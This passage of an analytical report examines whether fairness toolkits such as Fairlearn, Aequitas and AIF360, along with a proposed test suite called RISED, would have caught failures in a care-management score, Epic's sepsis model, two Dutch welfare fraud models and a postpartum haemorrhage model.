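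The missing test was need alignment. It would have taken very little software, since any hospital with race and diagnoses in its records could have compared the number of chronic conditions in Black and White patients near the cut-off. Fairlearn's MetricFrame can do this if the user supplies the condition counts. Even the overall averages suggested a problem, because Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients, but their average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th.

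The choice of a need measure is still debatable. The programme was partly meant to save money, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable label to have tried. They also note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, and the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse can help most. The chronic-conditions model was also worse at identifying high-cost patients. The top 3% it chose accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. And a real model probably could not reach the 46.5% in the simulation, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

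Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Sepsis alerts that missed most cases

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who call this the canonical deployment case, report that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised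 alerts in 18% of all stays. These figures imply that only about 13% of stays with an alert involved sepsis.

All three toolkits would have calculated the share of missed cases if a hospital had run them on its own records. But their summary figures compare groups, so a model that misses 67% of cases in every group gets a difference of zero and a ratio of 1, and Aequitas labels its false negative rate fair. An analyst would have found the failure by reading the false negative rates themselves, which Fairlearn reports for the whole test set and for each group.

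RISED might have missed it too, because none of its binding tests sets a minimum AUC or a maximum share of missed cases. Its calibration limit could have flagged the model, since several other evaluations found it poorly calibrated. The most direct test would have been to run the model on the hospital's own patients at its planned threshold and count the missed cases and the alerts.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would reduce the alert load, but it can only remove alerts, so the model would still have missed at least 67% of sepsis cases.

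Epic and the researchers also used different labels for sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A toolkit would have accepted either label, so a hospital that audited the model against billing codes could have gotten a reassuring result, much like one that checked the care score against costs.

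*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in external evaluations ranged from worse than chance (0.47) to fairly good (0.83).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fit to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, but the results varied a lot:

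| Health system | AUC | Threshold that finds 60% of cases (scale 0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. The excluded cases are patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. If Michigan had counted these patients as missed, the model would have found about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases (60% of the 70% that were not excluded).

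Wong, Currey and colleagues also audited fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no major deviations. The audit didn't cover the difference in thresholds or the number of false alarms. Because it compared AUCs, it also doesn't rule out differences between groups in missed cases at a particular threshold.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham before any decision to use it. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they applied. With the definition used in training, it ranged only from 0.88 to 0.92 across racial groups. It varied more by place of care. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in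 the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Any of the toolkits could have reported that difference if the user had entered place of care as the group, but an audit by race and sex would have missed it.

The silent run also showed that a useful threshold can be far from the usual defaults. A threshold of 9 out of 100 found 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. RISED's default sweep starts at 0.10, so it would have skipped that threshold.

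### Amsterdam's corrected welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a false positive burdened the applicant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and left out features such as nationality, gender and age.

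The city also tested the model for bias before using it, and ordinary parity metrics found a problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the original model. The ratios and verdicts follow Aequitas's rule, with Dutch applicants as the reference group:

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio | Verdict at τ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
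| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 | Unfair |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 | Unfair |
| False positives / all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 | Unfair |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 | Fair |

The city defined fairness by the third metric because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Computing that metric in Fairlearn takes one short function.

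The rates also imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy". By Chouldechova's identity, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the observed ratio. But the labels came from past investigations, which the city admitted involved subjective judgement. The base rates may therefore reflect how caseworkers treated people as well as what applicants did, and no toolkit could separate the two using these data.

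To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, a method that AIF360 also offers. Among applicants who needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who didn't need investigating. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included that statement in September 2025, two years after the city stopped using the model.

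In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

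An audit with any of the toolkits would have correctly warned of bias in the first model but falsely reassured users about the second. One likely reason for the false reassurance is that the training data differed greatly from live applications. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for the pilot, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

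Chance may explain part of the reversal. Assuming half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference in wrongful flags would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants or more. Fairlearn's bootstrap could have given a confidence interval for the gap before and after the pilot. The city's decision to stop is still easy to defend, because the model had also failed to reduce investigations. According to the project manager, the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

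A second silent run might have caught the problem earlier. Before the pilot, the city had run the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts had reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The corrected model would flag some different people, whom those experts might not have checked. It would have been better to test the correction by running the new model silently on new applications and having experts check the ones it flagged and a sample of the rest.

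The city also measured too few groups. It corrected only for nationality, and the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants grew as a result. The city said afterwards that it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model might still discriminate against women with a migration background even if the overall gap closed. Fairlearn and AIF360 can report results for such combinations, but only if the user specifies them.

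The city also audited caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the corrected model later disadvantaged. The toolkits can audit human decisions in the same way as a model's. Comparing the two matters because abandoning a model usually means going back to the old process.

### Rotterdam never ran the comparison

Parity metrics alone would probably have revealed the problem in Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021, the city gave welfare recipients a risk score for fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. *rotterdam risk score*, a web project based on the model, summarises an outside investigation that found apparent discrimination by gender and language skill. The Pulitzer Center also lists parents among the affected groups.

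Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias either. A single Fairlearn table of selection rates by gender and language skill would have given Rotterdam a reason to investigate years before journalists did. Determining whether the differences were justified would still have required reliable outcome data.

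The Rotterdam case is the strongest argument for the existing toolkits. Their most basic check would have found the problem, without a test for encoding stability or a better confidence interval.

### A haemorrhage model at new hospitals

The last case, a model that predicts postpartum haemorrhage (severe bleeding after childbirth) from information available when a woman is admitted to give birth, was tested before anyone relied on it. In its developers' data, from 2002 to 2008, the best version had an AUC of 0.93. Kovacheva and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, applied it to 87,662 deliveries at eight hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2015 and 2024 and found an AUC of 0.60. A new model trained on the same features reached 0.75 but overestimated the risk across a range of predictions.

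Parity metrics might have made the original model look better at the new hospitals. A model that has lost most of its ability to rank patients gives similar scores to patients who differ only in risk, so the gaps between groups can shrink as the model gets worse. Fairlearn would have reported the low AUC if the user had asked for it, and the calibration function from the second section would have shown that the new model overestimated risk. Aequitas would have missed the overestimation because it has no calibration check.

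Bellibatlu and colleagues cite this case while arguing for a packaged test of encoding stability, and say external validation is necessary but not sufficient. The case is better evidence for external validation, which is how the researchers found the problem. It's hard to say how much data recording contributed, because the patients, treatments and record systems had all changed since the original data, and a new model trained on the same features would partly adapt to any of these changes.

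The outcome can also depend on how staff record it. Kovacheva and colleagues counted an estimated blood loss of at least 1,000 ml, or a transfusion within 24 hours, as a haemorrhage. If a hospital started weighing blood-soaked materials instead of estimating the loss by eye, it could record more haemorrhages without a change in patients' health. An encoding test like RISED's changes only the inputs, so it would not detect this change in the label.

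Isolating the effect of encoding would have required records of the same deliveries in both the old and the new format. Without that comparison, the fall from 0.93 to 0.60 can't be read as a measure of encoding instability.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The right test is much easier to name once the failure is known. Before release, the buyers of the care score could have compared it with dozens of measures, including emergency visits, blood pressure and deaths, and some of these would have made the score look fair by accident. Obermeyer and colleagues had a reason to look at illness, and they had unusually good access to the model's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health.

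Studying only failed systems also can't show how often a test gives a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious label problem, and a need test flags all 10 along with 45 of the other 90. The test would have a perfect record in a study of those 10 failures, even though 45 of its 55 alarms across all 100 models would be false. This is a practical concern for RISED, since none of the seven clinical models in its paper passed every test.

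The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents immediately, but in other investigations Lighthouse had spent more than a year obtaining similar material. A secretive city with a worse model might never appear in a list of failures. Successful audits are also hard to find, because when a team finds a large gap and quietly drops the model, there is no scandal to report.

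Some failures are less likely to become public. Journalists and researchers look for unequal treatment and poor accuracy, and they can often find both in stored predictions. A score that arrives after a patient has gone home, or changes when a laboratory switches units, may lead only to a complaint to the hospital's IT department. The lack of a clear latency or encoding failure among these cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.
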